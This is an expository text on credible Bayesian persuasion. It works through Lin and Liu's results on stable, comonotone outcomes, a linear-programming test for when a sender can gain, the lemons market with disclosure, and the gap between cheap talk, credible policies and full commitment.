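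An outcome distribution is *comonotone* if a higher state never receives a lower action than a lower state does. Lemma 1 of Lin and Liu, a variant of a result in Rochet's 1987 paper, states that:

- if u_S is supermodular, every comonotone outcome distribution is cyclically monotone;
- if u_S is strictly supermodular, every cyclically monotone outcome distribution is comonotone.

A two-way swap is enough to prove the second claim. If the outcome is not comonotone, there are states θ < θ′ that receive actions a > a′. Swapping these actions gives the higher state the higher action, which raises the sender's payoff by strict supermodularity.

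To prove the first claim, we take any list of pairs from a comonotone outcome and number them from (θ₁, a₁) to (θ_n, a_n) so that neither the states nor the actions ever decrease. Suppose we then reassign the actions among the states. If θ_n no longer has a_n, then some other state θ_i has it, and θ_n has some action a_j ≤ a_n. Since θ_n ≥ θ_i, supermodularity implies that exchanging these two actions does not lower the sender's total payoff. We can then restore a_{n−1} to θ_{n−1} in the same way, and continue down the list until every state has its original action. No exchange lowers the total, so the original total is at least as high as the total after any reassignment, including any cycle.

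When the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, an outcome is stable if and only if it is obedient and comonotone. This limits how much she can pool states, because two different actions can both occur in at most one state. If both occurred in each of two states, the lower state would sometimes lead to the higher action while the higher state led to the lower one, which comonotonicity rules out.

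### When no information is credible

The car seller's problem generalises to any number of states and actions. Every stable outcome is a no-information outcome if the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular and the receiver's is submodular (Lin and Liu, Proposition 1). The proposition also covers the reverse case, where the sender's payoff is strictly submodular and the receiver's is supermodular, because listing the actions in the opposite order reverses the modularity of both payoffs. The car seller and her buyer are an example of the reverse case.

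To prove the proposition, suppose that a stable outcome uses two actions a₁ < a₂. Let Δ(θ) = u_R(θ, a₂) − u_R(θ, a₁) be the receiver's gain from the higher action. Obedience requires the average of Δ to be at most zero over the states in which he takes a₁ and at least zero over those in which he takes a₂. But the outcome is comonotone, so the states behind a₂ are at least as high as those behind a₁, and submodularity means that Δ never rises with the state. Therefore

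0 ≥ average of Δ behind a₁ ≥ average of Δ behind a₂ ≥ 0.

Both averages are zero, and Δ is at least as large in every state where the receiver takes a₁ as in any state where he takes a₂, so Δ must be zero in all of these states. The same holds for every pair of actions in the outcome, so in every state the receiver is indifferent among all the actions he ever takes.

Lin and Liu rule this out by assuming that no two actions give the receiver the same payoff in every state. Then only one action can occur, and it must be a best response to the prior. Without this assumption, a receiver with two duplicate actions would follow any recommendation between them. A sender who cared which one the receiver took could then gain by recommending the higher one in higher states.

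Players with opposed modularities may still share some interests. The car seller and the buyer each gain 1 from the sale of a high-quality car. But the seller gains more from selling a low-quality car, so she would replace high-quality cars with low-quality ones whenever she could.

### Shared modularity is not enough

One might expect a sender to be able to gain whenever both payoffs are supermodular and she could gain with full commitment. That is true with two states and two actions, but Lin and Liu give a counterexample with four actions. The state is H with probability 0.6 and L otherwise, and the payoffs are:

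| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, state H | −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender, state L | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Receiver, state H | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Receiver, state L | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both payoffs are strictly supermodular. As the receiver's belief in H rises, he switches from a₁ to a₂ at 0.25, to a₃ at 0.5 and to a₄ at 0.75. At the prior he takes a₃, which gives the sender an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

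With full commitment, she does best by moving his belief to 0.25 with probability 0.3 and to 0.75 with probability 0.7. He is indifferent at both beliefs and breaks ties in her favour, so he takes a₂ at 0.25 and a₃ at 0.75. Her payoff is 0.75 from a₂ and 0.875 from a₃, which averages 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.875 = 0.8375.

This policy isn't credible, because both actions occur in both states. If she swaps a case of H that gets a₂ with a case of L that gets a₃, she gains 0.25 from each. She can do this with a mass of 0.075, which would raise her payoff to 0.875 if the receiver kept responding the same way. But a₂ would then occur only in state L, where he would prefer a₁.

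To see that no stable outcome pays more than 0.8, recall that two actions can have at most one state in common. With only two states, at most one action can occur in both of them. After any other recommendation, the receiver is certain of the state and takes a₁ in L or a₄ in H, and either gives the sender 0. There are three cases to check for the action that occurs in both states:

- If it is a₃, the sender gets 1 for each unit of H assigned to it and 0.5 for each unit of L. Her payoff is at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, which she gets only by disclosing nothing.
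- If it is a₂, obedience requires at least as much L as H behind it. L has a total probability of 0.4, so a₂ has a probability of at most 0.8 and she gets at most 0.6.
- If it is a₁ or a₄, or if no action occurs in both states, she gets at most 0.

To gain, the sender needs two messages that each leave the receiver unsure between H and L, but with two states she can credibly send only one. Adding intermediate states can solve this problem. Suppose the state is a score s between 0 and 1, and each player's payoff at score s is s times the payoff in H plus 1 − s times the payoff in L. If 30 percent of cases score 0.25 and 70 percent score 0.75, the average score is again 0.6. Under full disclosure, the receiver now takes a₂ at the low score and a₃ at the high one. This outcome is obedient and comonotone, and it gives the sender a payoff of 0.8375.

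### Three conditions that guarantee a gain

Lin and Liu's Proposition 2 gives three conditions under which the sender can gain from a stable outcome, assuming that both payoffs are supermodular. The proposition also assumes that the receiver has no duplicate actions and that each of his actions is a best response to some belief. The conditions are:

1. **The highest action is dominant.** The sender strictly prefers the highest action in every state. For generic priors, she can then gain from a stable outcome whenever she could gain with full commitment.
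2. **The sender favours extreme actions in extreme states.** She strictly prefers the highest action in the highest state and the lowest action in the lowest state. She can then gain for generic priors.
3. **Full disclosure beats silence.** She strictly prefers some fully revealing outcome to every no-information outcome. She can then gain at any prior at which this holds.

The school meets the dominance condition because it always wants its students hired. Lin and Liu illustrate the extremes condition with a doctor and a patient who both want aggressive treatment if the illness is severe and no treatment if the patient is healthy, but may disagree about cases in between.

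The proof under dominance adapts the belief-splitting argument that Kamenica and Gentzkow use for a sender with full commitment. Let a° be the receiver's unique best response to the prior, and let ā and θ̄ be the highest action and state. If a° = ā, the sender already gets her favourite action and cannot gain. Otherwise, let her recommend ā on a small probability mass ε of state θ̄, and a° in all other cases.

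- **The receiver obeys a°.** Removing a small amount of θ̄ barely changes his belief, and he strictly preferred a° at the prior.
- **The receiver obeys ā.** He is now certain that the state is θ̄. By assumption, ā is a best response to some belief, so its expected advantage over any other action is at least zero at that belief. Supermodularity makes this advantage largest in the highest state, so ā is also a best response to θ̄.
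- **The outcome is comonotone.** Only the highest state ever gets ā, and every state can get a°. By Lemma 1, the outcome is cyclically monotone.

The sender gains ε[u_S(θ̄, ā) − u_S(θ̄, a°)], which is positive. Kamenica and Gentzkow's construction can use any belief the sender would want to share, but here she must split off an extreme state to keep the outcome comonotone.

Under the extremes condition, the receiver's best response to the prior, a°, cannot be both the highest and the lowest action. If it isn't the highest, the same argument applies. If it isn't the lowest, the sender splits off a little of the lowest state and recommends the lowest action for that part. The argument only requires that the sender prefer ā to a° in the highest state, or the lowest action to a° in the lowest state. Neither holds in the four-action example, where she prefers the default a₃ to a₄ in state H and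 to a₁ in state L.

The proof is shorter when full disclosure beats silence. If the receiver has a unique best action in each state, supermodularity implies that this action never falls as the state rises, so full disclosure is comonotone and hence stable. If he is indifferent in some states, a fully revealing outcome may assign action a to a state θ and a lower action a′ to a higher state θ′. Because a is optimal in θ, supermodularity makes it at least as good as a′ in θ′. Since a′ is optimal in θ′, both actions must be optimal in both states. The sender can therefore swap them without violating obedience or lowering her payoff. Repeating such swaps makes the outcome comonotone.

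Even a very biased sender can gain by promising full disclosure. Suppose the state θ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and the receiver chooses an action a from the same three numbers. He loses (a − θ)² and the sender loses (a − θ − b)², so she wants his action to exceed the state by b. She loses b² under full disclosure. Without information, he chooses 1 and she loses b² + 2/3 on average, so full disclosure gains her 2/3 whatever her bias. It is also stable, because her payoff is strictly supermodular. In cheap talk with b = 10, she would want the highest action in every state, so her messages could not convey anything useful. Fixing the message frequencies prevents her from always recommending the highest action, and she would rather recommend it in the highest state than in a lower one.

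### What "generic priors" excludes

A set of priors is generic if it leaves out only a set of zero volume. Here it leaves out the priors at which the receiver has more than one best action. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, these priors lie on finitely many zero-volume slices of the set of beliefs.

At such a prior, a sender whose favourite action is dominant may be unable to gain from a stable outcome even though she could gain with full commitment. For example, suppose the receiver is the same as in the four-action example but the prior is exactly 0.5, where he is indifferent between a₂ and a₃. The sender's payoffs from the four actions are 0, 1.5, 2.1 and 3 in state L, and 0, 1.51, 2.12 and 3.03 in state H. These payoffs are strictly supermodular, and a₄ is her favourite action in both states.

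Without information, the receiver breaks the tie in the sender's favour by taking a₃, which gives her 2.11. With full commitment, she can move his belief to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, so that he takes a₂ or a₄ and she gets about 2.26. This outcome isn't stable because it requires two blurred messages. If she blurs only the message that leads to a₂, or only the one that leads to a₄, she gets at most about 2.0. If she blurs only the message that leads to a₃, she gets at most 2.11.

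The small split no longer works either. If she recommends a₄ for a few cases of H, the receiver's belief in the remaining cases falls below 0.5 and he switches from a₃ to a₂, which lowers her payoff by about 0.6 in nearly every case. At a prior of 0.51, he would still take a₃ after a small enough split, and she would gain.

### A finite test

The conditions in Proposition 2 are sufficient but not necessary, and they require ordered states and actions. We can derive a test for any finite problem from Theorem 1. As described earlier, we solve one linear program for each set of pairs that satisfies the cycle inequalities.

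Let S be such a set, and let W(S) be the value of the linear program that chooses π to

maximise Σ π(θ, a) u_S(θ, a)

subject to

- π(θ, a) ≥ 0 for pairs in S, and π(θ, a) = 0 for all other pairs;
- Σ_a π(θ, a) = μ₀(θ) for every state θ;
- Σ_θ π(θ, a)[u_R(θ, a) − u_R(θ, b)] ≥ 0 for all actions a and b.

Every solution that satisfies these constraints is obedient. It is also cyclically monotone, because any cycle among the pairs that occur is a cycle in S. It is therefore stable. Conversely, every stable outcome satisfies the constraints of the program in which S is the set of pairs that occur in it. The sender's best stable payoff is therefore the largest W(S), and she gains if and only if

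max over S of W(S) > v(μ₀).

We can ignore programs with no feasible solution. At least one program is always feasible, because a set that assigns the default action to every state satisfies the cycle inequalities. Enlarging S cannot lower W(S), so we need only consider *maximal* sets, those to which we cannot add another pair without violating a cycle inequality.

For example, suppose a clinic advises patients, 30 percent of whom have a severe condition and 70 percent a mild one. Each patient chooses between no treatment, treatment at the clinic and treatment at a hospital. The payoffs are:

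| | No treatment | Clinic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's payoff, severe | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Clinic's payoff, mild | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Patient's payoff, severe | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Patient's payoff, mild | 0 | −1 | −1.9 |

A patient is willing to be treated at the clinic if he thinks the probability that his condition is severe is between 0.5 and 0.9, and at the hospital if he thinks it is at least 0.9. Both payoffs are strictly supermodular, but none of Proposition 2's conditions holds. The clinic never wants to send anyone to the hospital, and full disclosure would give it a payoff of −0.3, compared with 0 from saying nothing.

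Under comonotonicity, at most one action can occur in both states, so there are three maximal sets:

| Action allowed in both states | Best obedient outcome | W(S) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Nobody gets treatment | 0 |
| Clinic | All severe cases and 3/7 of mild ones go to the clinic | 0.9 |
| Hospital | All severe cases go to the hospital | −0.3 |

The clinic can therefore gain 0.9 in a stable outcome. In the middle program, patients who go to the clinic believe there is a probability of exactly 0.5 that their condition is severe. If the clinic swapped a severe case for a mild one, it would lose 1, so it has no reason to reassign its advice among patients.

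In Lin and Liu's four-action example, the same test gives four programs, one for each choice of the action allowed in both states. Their values are 0 for a₁, 0.6 for a₂, 0.8 for a₃ and 0 for a₄. The largest value equals the no-information payoff, so the sender cannot gain.

### Why one linear program is not enough

The average of two stable outcomes may be unstable, as it was when the school applied its best policy to half of its students and failed the rest. The school's stable outcomes fill only two edges of the triangle of obedient outcomes, and the average of a point on one and a point on the other usually lies on neither.

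Any single linear program that allows both points must also allow their average. The test avoids this problem by solving a separate program for each edge. In one program, no low-ability student passes, and in the other, no high-ability student fails.

The school could still achieve the average payoff of two stable policies by publicly dividing its students into two halves and applying a different policy to each, if the employer could check the number of passes in each half and the school could not move students between them. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, shows that in a long-run relationship where the receiver tracks message frequencies, the players can also achieve any average of the payoffs from different stable policies by using each one for part of the time. In both cases, the average exceeds the no-information payoff only if the payoff from at least one of the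 policies does.

### How the test grows

With n states and k actions there are 2^(nk) sets of state-action pairs, but far fewer maximal ones. If the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular, each maximal set is a staircase on the grid of states and actions. It starts at the lowest state and lowest action, and each step moves up by either one state or one action until it reaches the highest of both. Every staircase contains n + k − 1 pairs. There are n − 1 steps up in the state and k − 1 in the action, in any order, so the number of staircases is

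(n + k − 2)! / [(n − 1)! (k − 1)!].

This number is also an upper bound for payoffs that are not supermodular. We can see why using a product of simplices, a geometric object with one corner for each state-action pair. Ardila and Billey (2007), in *Flag arrangements and triangulations of products of simplices*, note that ways of cutting it into pieces arise naturally in transport problems. If we raise each corner to a height equal to the sender's payoff from that pair and stretch a sheet tightly over the top, as with the concave closure, each flat piece of the sheet corresponds to a maximal cyclically monotone set, because its slopes give the message prices that support the set.

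When no coincidental ties occur, every piece is a simplex. *Tropical types and associated cellular resolutions* (2010) explains that each simplex corresponds to a tree linking states to actions, which again has n + k − 1 links. *Products of Foldable Triangulations* notes that all the simplices have the same volume, so their number is the total volume divided by the volume of one simplex, as in the formula above. Ties can only reduce this number, by merging pieces. In the extreme case where the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, there is one piece, and the test becomes the linear program for full commitment.

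The number of programs grows at very different rates depending on what we hold fixed:

| States | Actions | Maximum number of programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 220 |
| 10 | 10 | 48,620 |
| 20 | 20 | about 35 billion |

With two actions and a strictly supermodular payoff, there is one program for each state. In that program, the state may receive both actions, all higher states receive the high action, and all lower states receive the low one. With n states and a fixed number of actions k, the number of programs grows roughly like n to the power k − 1, so the test remains practical with many states. When states and actions increase together, the number of programs grows exponentially. This doesn't prove that the problem itself is hard, because another method might avoid checking every set.

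A computer can solve the full-commitment problem in time polynomial in its size. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* contrasts this with cheap talk, where Babichenko and colleagues showed in 2023 that even determining whether the sender can do better than by sending uninformative messages is NP-hard. A fast method for every case of this cheap-talk problem would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody knows one.

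## Can a seller escape the market for lemons by disclosing quality?

The car seller who could not credibly sell anything faced a fixed price. In most markets a better rating also raises the price, so a seller has more to gain from honest ratings. Lin and Liu therefore ask whether the car seller can use such ratings to sell her good cars when buyers bid for each car.

### Adverse selection

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how *adverse selection* can make a market fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Buyers of used cars will pay only for average quality. At that price, the owners of the best cars prefer to keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer less, and more owners withdraw.

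In an extreme case, nobody trades even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner. Suppose owners' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price p, only owners with values up to p will sell. Their cars are worth p/2 to them on average, and so 0.75p to buyers. Buyers would therefore lose money at any positive price.

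### A market with two bidders

In Lin and Liu's version, the state θ is the car's value to the seller, a number between 0 and 1 that she knows. Two buyers each value the car at v(θ), which rises with θ and always exceeds it, so there are gains from trading every car. The buyers' average value under the prior is below 1. The seller first chooses a disclosure policy, which produces a public message m about the car. She then names the lowest price she will accept, while each buyer makes a bid. If the higher bid is at least her ask, the higher bidder gets the car and pays his bid. Otherwise she keeps it.

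Her ask determines whether she sells but not what she is paid, so she can do no better than to ask exactly θ. At a highest bid of p she therefore gets max{θ, p}. Competition between the buyers drives their expected profit to zero, so the price after message m satisfies

p(m) = E[v(θ) | θ ≤ p(m), m].

The buyers take into account both the message and the fact that the seller is willing to part with the car at that price.

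### Swapping the labels

Suppose a car is worth 0.2 or 0.8 to the seller with equal probability, and buyers value each car 0.1 more than she does. A random car is worth 0.6 to buyers, but at that price the seller would keep a good one. Buyers therefore expect only bad cars and bid 0.3.

| Policy | Bad car | Good car | Seller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Sells for 0.3 | Stays with seller, worth 0.8 | 0.55 |
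| Full disclosure | Sells for 0.3 | Sells for 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Swapped labels | Sells for 0.9 | Stays with seller, worth 0.8 | 0.85 |

A seller who can commit cannot get an average payoff above 0.60, because buyers break even and every car is already sold. Other policies can also yield 0.60. If she called a tenth of the bad cars good, the price of a "good" car would fall to about 0.845, but she would sell more cars at that price and her average payoff would be the same.

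If buyers see only how often each message is sent, the seller can swap the labels on good and bad cars. Half the cars are still labeled "good", so buyers still bid 0.9 for them. Buyers now overpay by 0.6 on those cars, or 0.3 on average across all cars. The seller gains only 0.25, because the good cars no longer sell and their gains from trade, worth 0.05 on average, are lost. Full disclosure is therefore not credible.

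### No credible policy beats silence

Lin and Liu's Proposition 4 states that no credible policy gives the seller a higher payoff than her best equilibrium with no information. The conflict is similar to the one in their earlier result on opposed modularities, but that result does not cover this market because the seller's gain from a higher price is only weakly smaller when the car is better. If two cars would both sell at either of two prices, she does not care which car gets which price.

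The proof first shows that under a credible policy, the same cars sell whatever the message. Let p_min be the lowest price that follows any message. Suppose that a car with value θ̂ above p_min sometimes gets a message that leads to a higher price p̂. Some car worth less than p_min to the seller must get the message that leads to p_min, because that price is the average of v(θ) over the cars she sells at it, and v(θ) exceeds θ. If she swaps the messages of these two cars, the worse car sells for p̂ instead of p_min. She keeps the better car, worth θ̂, instead of getting max{θ̂, p̂}. Her total gain is

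p̂ − p_min + θ̂ − max{θ̂, p̂} = min{θ̂, p̂} − p_min,

which is positive. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for each pair of cars, or 0.25 per car.

Under a credible policy, then, every car worth more than p_min gets a message that leads to the price p_min, and the seller keeps it. Every car worth p_min or less sells after any message. Since buyers break even, the seller's payoff is

Σ_{θ ≤ p_min} μ₀(θ) v(θ) + Σ_{θ > p_min} μ₀(θ) θ,

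which depends on the policy only through the threshold p_min.

We still need to find a no-information equilibrium with at least as much trade. Let φ(x) = E[v(θ) | θ ≤ x] be the average value to buyers, under the prior, of the cars that would sell at price x.

1. After each message, the price equals the average value to buyers of the cars that sell, and it is at least p_min. Averaging over messages, weighted by how many cars sell after each, gives φ(p_min) ≥ p_min.
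2. φ never falls as x rises, and φ(1) is below 1. So φ maps the interval from p_min to 1 into itself.
3. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, a function of this kind has a largest fixed point, a price p₀ ≥ p_min with φ(p₀) = p₀.
4. At any price x above p₀, φ(x) is below x, so a buyer who bid more than p₀ would lose money. Both buyers bidding p₀ is therefore an equilibrium when the seller discloses nothing.

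In this equilibrium the seller sells every car she sold under the credible policy, and perhaps others. Each additional sale adds v(θ) − θ to her payoff, so she does at least as well by saying nothing.

According to the abstract of the published paper, the seller can credibly disclose no *useful* information. Lin and Liu do not rule out informative policies, and such a policy can even make the seller worse off. Suppose that 40 percent of cars are worth 0.20 to her, 50 percent are worth 0.25 and 10 percent are worth 0.33, and that buyers again value each car at 0.1 more than she does. Without information, the average car is worth 0.338 to buyers, so every car sells at that price.

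If the seller identifies the middle cars and pools the best and worst, the middle cars sell for 0.35. The pooled cars are worth only 0.326 to buyers on average, so she keeps the best ones and sells the worst for 0.30. This policy is credible because swapping the labels of a middle car and one of the worst leaves her total payoff unchanged, and swapping the labels of a middle car and one of the best lowers it by 0.03. But her average payoff is 0.328, which is 0.01 less than she would get by staying silent.

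### Several receivers and a sender who acts

The lemons market has two receivers, and the sender also takes an action, so Lin and Liu extend their definition. All receivers see the same public message, while the sender also knows the state. Everyone then acts simultaneously, and their strategies must form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given what he knows and how the others behave. The credibility condition is unchanged, with these strategies held fixed.

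In their 2021 version, Lin and Liu characterise stable outcomes in this setting. A stable outcome must be obedient for every player, including the sender, and cyclically monotone for the sender's *indirect payoff*, which is her payoff from her best response to a given state and given receiver actions. In the lemons market, this payoff is max{θ, p}.

The indirect payoff matters because the seller can react to her own deception. Under full disclosure, one good car and one bad car bring her 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. If she swapped the labels but also had to swap her asking prices, she would sell the bad car for 0.9 and the good one for 0.3, still 1.2 in total. She gains from the swap only because she can refuse 0.3 for the good car and keep it, which is worth 0.8 to her and raises the total to 1.7.

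A seller who had to accept the highest bid could therefore disclose quality credibly, but she would not need to. Buyers would no longer worry that she was holding back the good cars, so they would bid 0.6 for a random car, and she would get as much by staying silent as by disclosing fully.

Lin and Liu's 2021 version also applies the definition to bank stress tests. A regulator publishes a test result, and two investors decide whether to lend to the bank or withdraw. If both lend, the bank is safe. Otherwise it defaults with a probability d(θ) that is lower for healthier banks, and a default costs society L. Lending alone is worthwhile only if the bank is healthy enough, and the regulator assumes that both investors withdraw whenever that is an equilibrium. She values the return η(θ) that the bank earns on each investor's funds, which is higher at healthier banks. When both investors lend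 instead of withdrawing, she gains

2η(θ) + d(θ)L.

Suppose a strong bank earns 0.3 and defaults with probability 0.1, while a weak one earns 0.1 and defaults with probability 0.5. The regulator gains 0.6 + 0.1L from saving the strong bank and 0.2 + 0.5L from saving the weak one. If L is below 1, she prefers to save the strong bank, as investors do, and a test that passes strong banks is credible. If L is above 1, she would rather pass the weak bank, so no test that leads investors to fund only some banks is credible. Lin and Liu prove more generally that the regulator's best full-commitment outcome is stable when L is small enough, and that only no-information outcomes are stable when L is large enough.

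These results assume public messages. With private messages, each receiver could check only the frequencies of his own messages. For example, a regulator who told each of two investors that half the banks were safe could secretly change whether both heard this about the same banks.

### What would make disclosure credible

Lin and Liu suggest that their result helps explain why universities can rely on their own grades, while car dealers turn to warranties and outside certification. Akerlof's paper already had a section on such "counteracting institutions". The seller in Lin and Liu's model has no warranties or outside certification, and buyers see only how often she sends each message. Changing any of these assumptions can make full disclosure credible.

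A warranty makes it expensive for the seller to swap the labels of a good car and a bad one. Suppose she must pay w whenever a car she sold as good turns out to be bad. If she labels cars truthfully, she never pays, so the prices under full disclosure stay the same. The swap now gains her 0.5 − w, so full disclosure is credible if w is at least 0.5. The warranty requires a court or some other third party that can verify the car's quality after the sale.

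Buyers might also learn something about how accurate the labels are. Swapping every label leaves the frequencies unchanged but reduces the share of correct labels from 100 percent to zero. *Persuasion for the long run* studies a sender who faces a sequence of short-lived receivers and cares about her public record. A record that shows coarse summary statistics of her past accuracy can support the full-commitment outcome without lowering her payoff.

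An honest outside inspector removes the seller's control over the labels. In the example, a certificate raises her payoff from a good car from 0.8 to 0.9, so she would pay up to 0.1 for it. Certification may work less well when it is costly or when the seller's evidence is weak. In a model by Massazza, buyers can fully separate good items from bad ones only if the seller's evidence is precise enough relative to the gap in quality, or if authentication is perfect and free. When the seller's evidence is very uninformative, welfare can be higher without authentication than with a perfect but costly test, despite more fraud.

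The person who discloses can have a financial interest in the sales, as long as she does not own the cars. A broker who earned a fixed fee per sale would have no reason to swap the labels in the example, because every car sells when the labels are truthful and only the bad ones sell after a swap.

In other markets, such a broker might prefer to disclose only part of the information. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) studies a designer who can commit to a disclosure policy in a market where some goods cost their sellers more than they are worth to buyers. Full disclosure is best if the designer cares only about efficiency, but not if she wants as many trades as possible. In one example, three quarters of the goods are worthless to buyers and cost 1/8, and the rest are worth 1 and cost 1/2. Under full disclosure, only the valuable quarter of the goods sells.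 If the designer instead pools each valuable good with one worthless good, the pooled goods sell for 1/2 and half of all goods are sold, although each sale of a worthless good wastes 1/8. Like the prosecutor, a broker paid per sale could credibly follow this policy.

Lin and Liu also assume that the seller knows the quality and cannot choose to remain ignorant of it. In *Lemonade from lemons*, Kartik and Zhong (2026) study which payoffs are possible when a seller posts a price to a single buyer and the information on each side varies. If neither side knows the quality, the seller gets all the gains from trade, just as she does when both know it. In the two-bidder example, a seller who did not know which car she had would value it at 0.5 on average and sell it for 0.6, which gives her the same payoff as full disclosure.

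If a seller could prove quality with documents she could withhold but not forge, buyers could treat her silence as a sign of low quality. Lecture notes from MIT describe this principle as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's.

Letting the seller choose the quality would not help her. In their 2021 version, Lin and Liu consider a sender whose effort determines the state and who promises to disclose how hard she worked. If receivers rewarded good reports, she could make as little effort as possible and still send good reports as often as she had promised.

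## How much of the full-commitment payoff can a credible sender keep?

A sender can gain from a credible policy and still earn much less than she would with full commitment. Let U_talk, U_cred and U_full be her best expected payoffs under cheap talk, under a credible policy and under full commitment, when the receiver responds optimally in each case. Then

U_talk ≤ U_cred ≤ U_full.

Jain states both inequalities for a receiver who may randomise. Let α(a | m) be the probability that the receiver takes action a after message m. The sender's expected payoff from sending message m in state θ is then Σ_a α(a | m) u_S(θ, a).

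In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the sender sends only messages that give her the highest payoff in the current state. No other policy, including any with the same message frequencies, gives her a higher payoff, so her policy is credible. This proves the first inequality. A cheap-talk equilibrium is a credible policy in which every message price is zero.

The receiver best responds to a credible policy, so the resulting outcome distribution is obedient. The second inequality follows because U_full is the sender's highest payoff among all obedient outcome distributions.

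U_cred can equal either bound:

| Sender | Cheap talk | Credible policy | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seller | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| School | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Cheap talk does not help any of these senders, because each wants the same action in every state.

### When the receiver may randomise

The first inequality can fail if we let the receiver randomise under cheap talk but not under a credible policy. Take the receiver from Lin and Liu's four-action example, who switches actions at beliefs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in state H. Let the two states be equally likely, and let the sender's payoffs be:

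| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State H | 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| State L | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

Suppose the sender uses two messages that move the receiver's belief to 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. At 0.25 he is indifferent between a₁ and a₂, so he can take a₁ with probability 1/3 and a₂ with probability 2/3. The first message is then worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 to the sender in state H and (2/3) × 1.5 = 1 in state L. If he takes a₄ with probability 1/3 and a₃ with probability 2/3 at a belief of 0.75, the second message is also worth 1 to her in both states. She is therefore indifferent between the messages, so this is a cheap-talk equilibrium. It gives her 1, which is also her full-commitment payoff, because v never exceeds 1.

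If the receiver cannot randomise, the sender gets only her no-information payoff of 0.5, because she could gain by swapping any two actions that occur. A swap is profitable if the action with the larger difference u_S(H, a) − u_S(L, a) sometimes occurs in L and the other sometimes occurs in H. The difference is −4 for a₄, −2 for a₂, 2 for a₃ and 4 for a₁. The receiver takes a₁ only if L is likely, takes a₄ only if H is likely, and takes a₂ and a₃ only if both states are possible, so every pair of actions meets this condition.

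The outcome of the cheap-talk equilibrium is not cyclically monotone either, since all four actions occur in both states. But the sender chooses only messages and cannot control which action the receiver's randomisation produces, so she cannot make the profitable swaps. Lin and Liu's characterisation of stable outcomes thus depends on the receiver not randomising. They explain that they assume this to set aside the possibility that he randomises to deter the sender's deviations.

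The next two results hold with or without randomisation, because in each case a stable outcome without it already gives the sender U_full.

### Payoffs that separate state and action

Suppose the sender's payoff is the sum of a term that depends on the state and a term that depends on the action:

u_S(θ, a) = f(θ) + w(a).

Writing P(a) for the frequency of action a, her expected payoff is

Σ_θ μ₀(θ) f(θ) + Σ_a P(a) w(a).

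The prior fixes the first sum and the message frequencies fix the second, so no undetectable reshuffle changes the sender's payoff. Every obedient outcome distribution is therefore stable, and U_cred = U_full.

The prosecutor's payoff is the special case where f is zero. The result also covers an aid agency that wants large donations and dislikes severe disasters, as long as an extra donation is worth as much to it in a mild disaster as in a severe one. A payoff separates in this way exactly when swapping the actions of two states never changes the sender's total payoff.

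Lin and Liu point out that many persuasion models assume a sender who cares only about the receiver's action. In those models, it is enough for her to publish her message frequencies and keep to them, without committing to an entire disclosure policy.

### Two actions and supermodular payoffs

The school gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one, so its payoff does not separate, but it also keeps its full-commitment payoff. Lin and Liu's Proposition 3 generalises this case. If the receiver has two actions and both payoffs are supermodular, at least one best full-commitment outcome is stable, and all of them are if the sender's payoff is strictly supermodular.

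To prove this, call the actions 0 and 1, and let g_S(θ) and g_R(θ) be the sender's and receiver's gains from action 1 over action 0. By supermodularity, neither gain falls as the state rises. Take a best full-commitment outcome and suppose that it is not cyclically monotone. With two actions, there must then be a profitable two-way swap. In other words, some state θ sometimes gets action 1, some state θ′ sometimes gets action 0, and

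g_S(θ′) > g_S(θ).

Since g_S never falls, θ′ must be the higher state, so g_R(θ′) ≥ g_R(θ). Swapping a small probability ε between the two states changes the receiver's total gain from obeying "take action 1" by ε[g_R(θ′) − g_R(θ)], which is not negative. His total gain from obeying "take action 0" changes by the same amount, because the swap replaces θ′ with θ in that group, and he gains at least as much from action 1 in θ′ as in θ. The new outcome is therefore obedient and gives the sender a higher payoff, which contradicts the assumption that the original was best.

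So any reshuffle that would tempt the sender is also acceptable to the receiver, and a sender with full commitment would already have included it in her announced policy. This argument applies to every best full-commitment outcome, even when the sender's payoff is only weakly supermodular. Lin and Liu instead use a 2021 theorem by Jeffrey Mensch. In Mensch's setting, a series of swaps can turn any obedient outcome into a comonotone one without ever lowering either player's payoff.

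Lin and Liu apply the result to Jia Xiang's 2021 study of physicians in China, which assumes that a doctor commits to a recommendation policy that patients can observe. In practice, patients may know only how often the doctor makes each recommendation. That is enough to support the doctor's best full-commitment policy, because patients choose between two options and both sides' payoffs in Xiang's model are supermodular.

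### Why the proof needs two actions

With three or more actions, a swap that gives a higher state the higher action can break obedience. It makes the receiver more willing to take that action instead of a lower one, but it may also make him prefer an even higher one. In Lin and Liu's four-action example, the swap that tempts the sender would make the receiver take a₄ instead of a₃ and a₁ instead of a₂. A credible sender loses her whole gain because she cannot promise to avoid this swap, as a sender with full commitment can.

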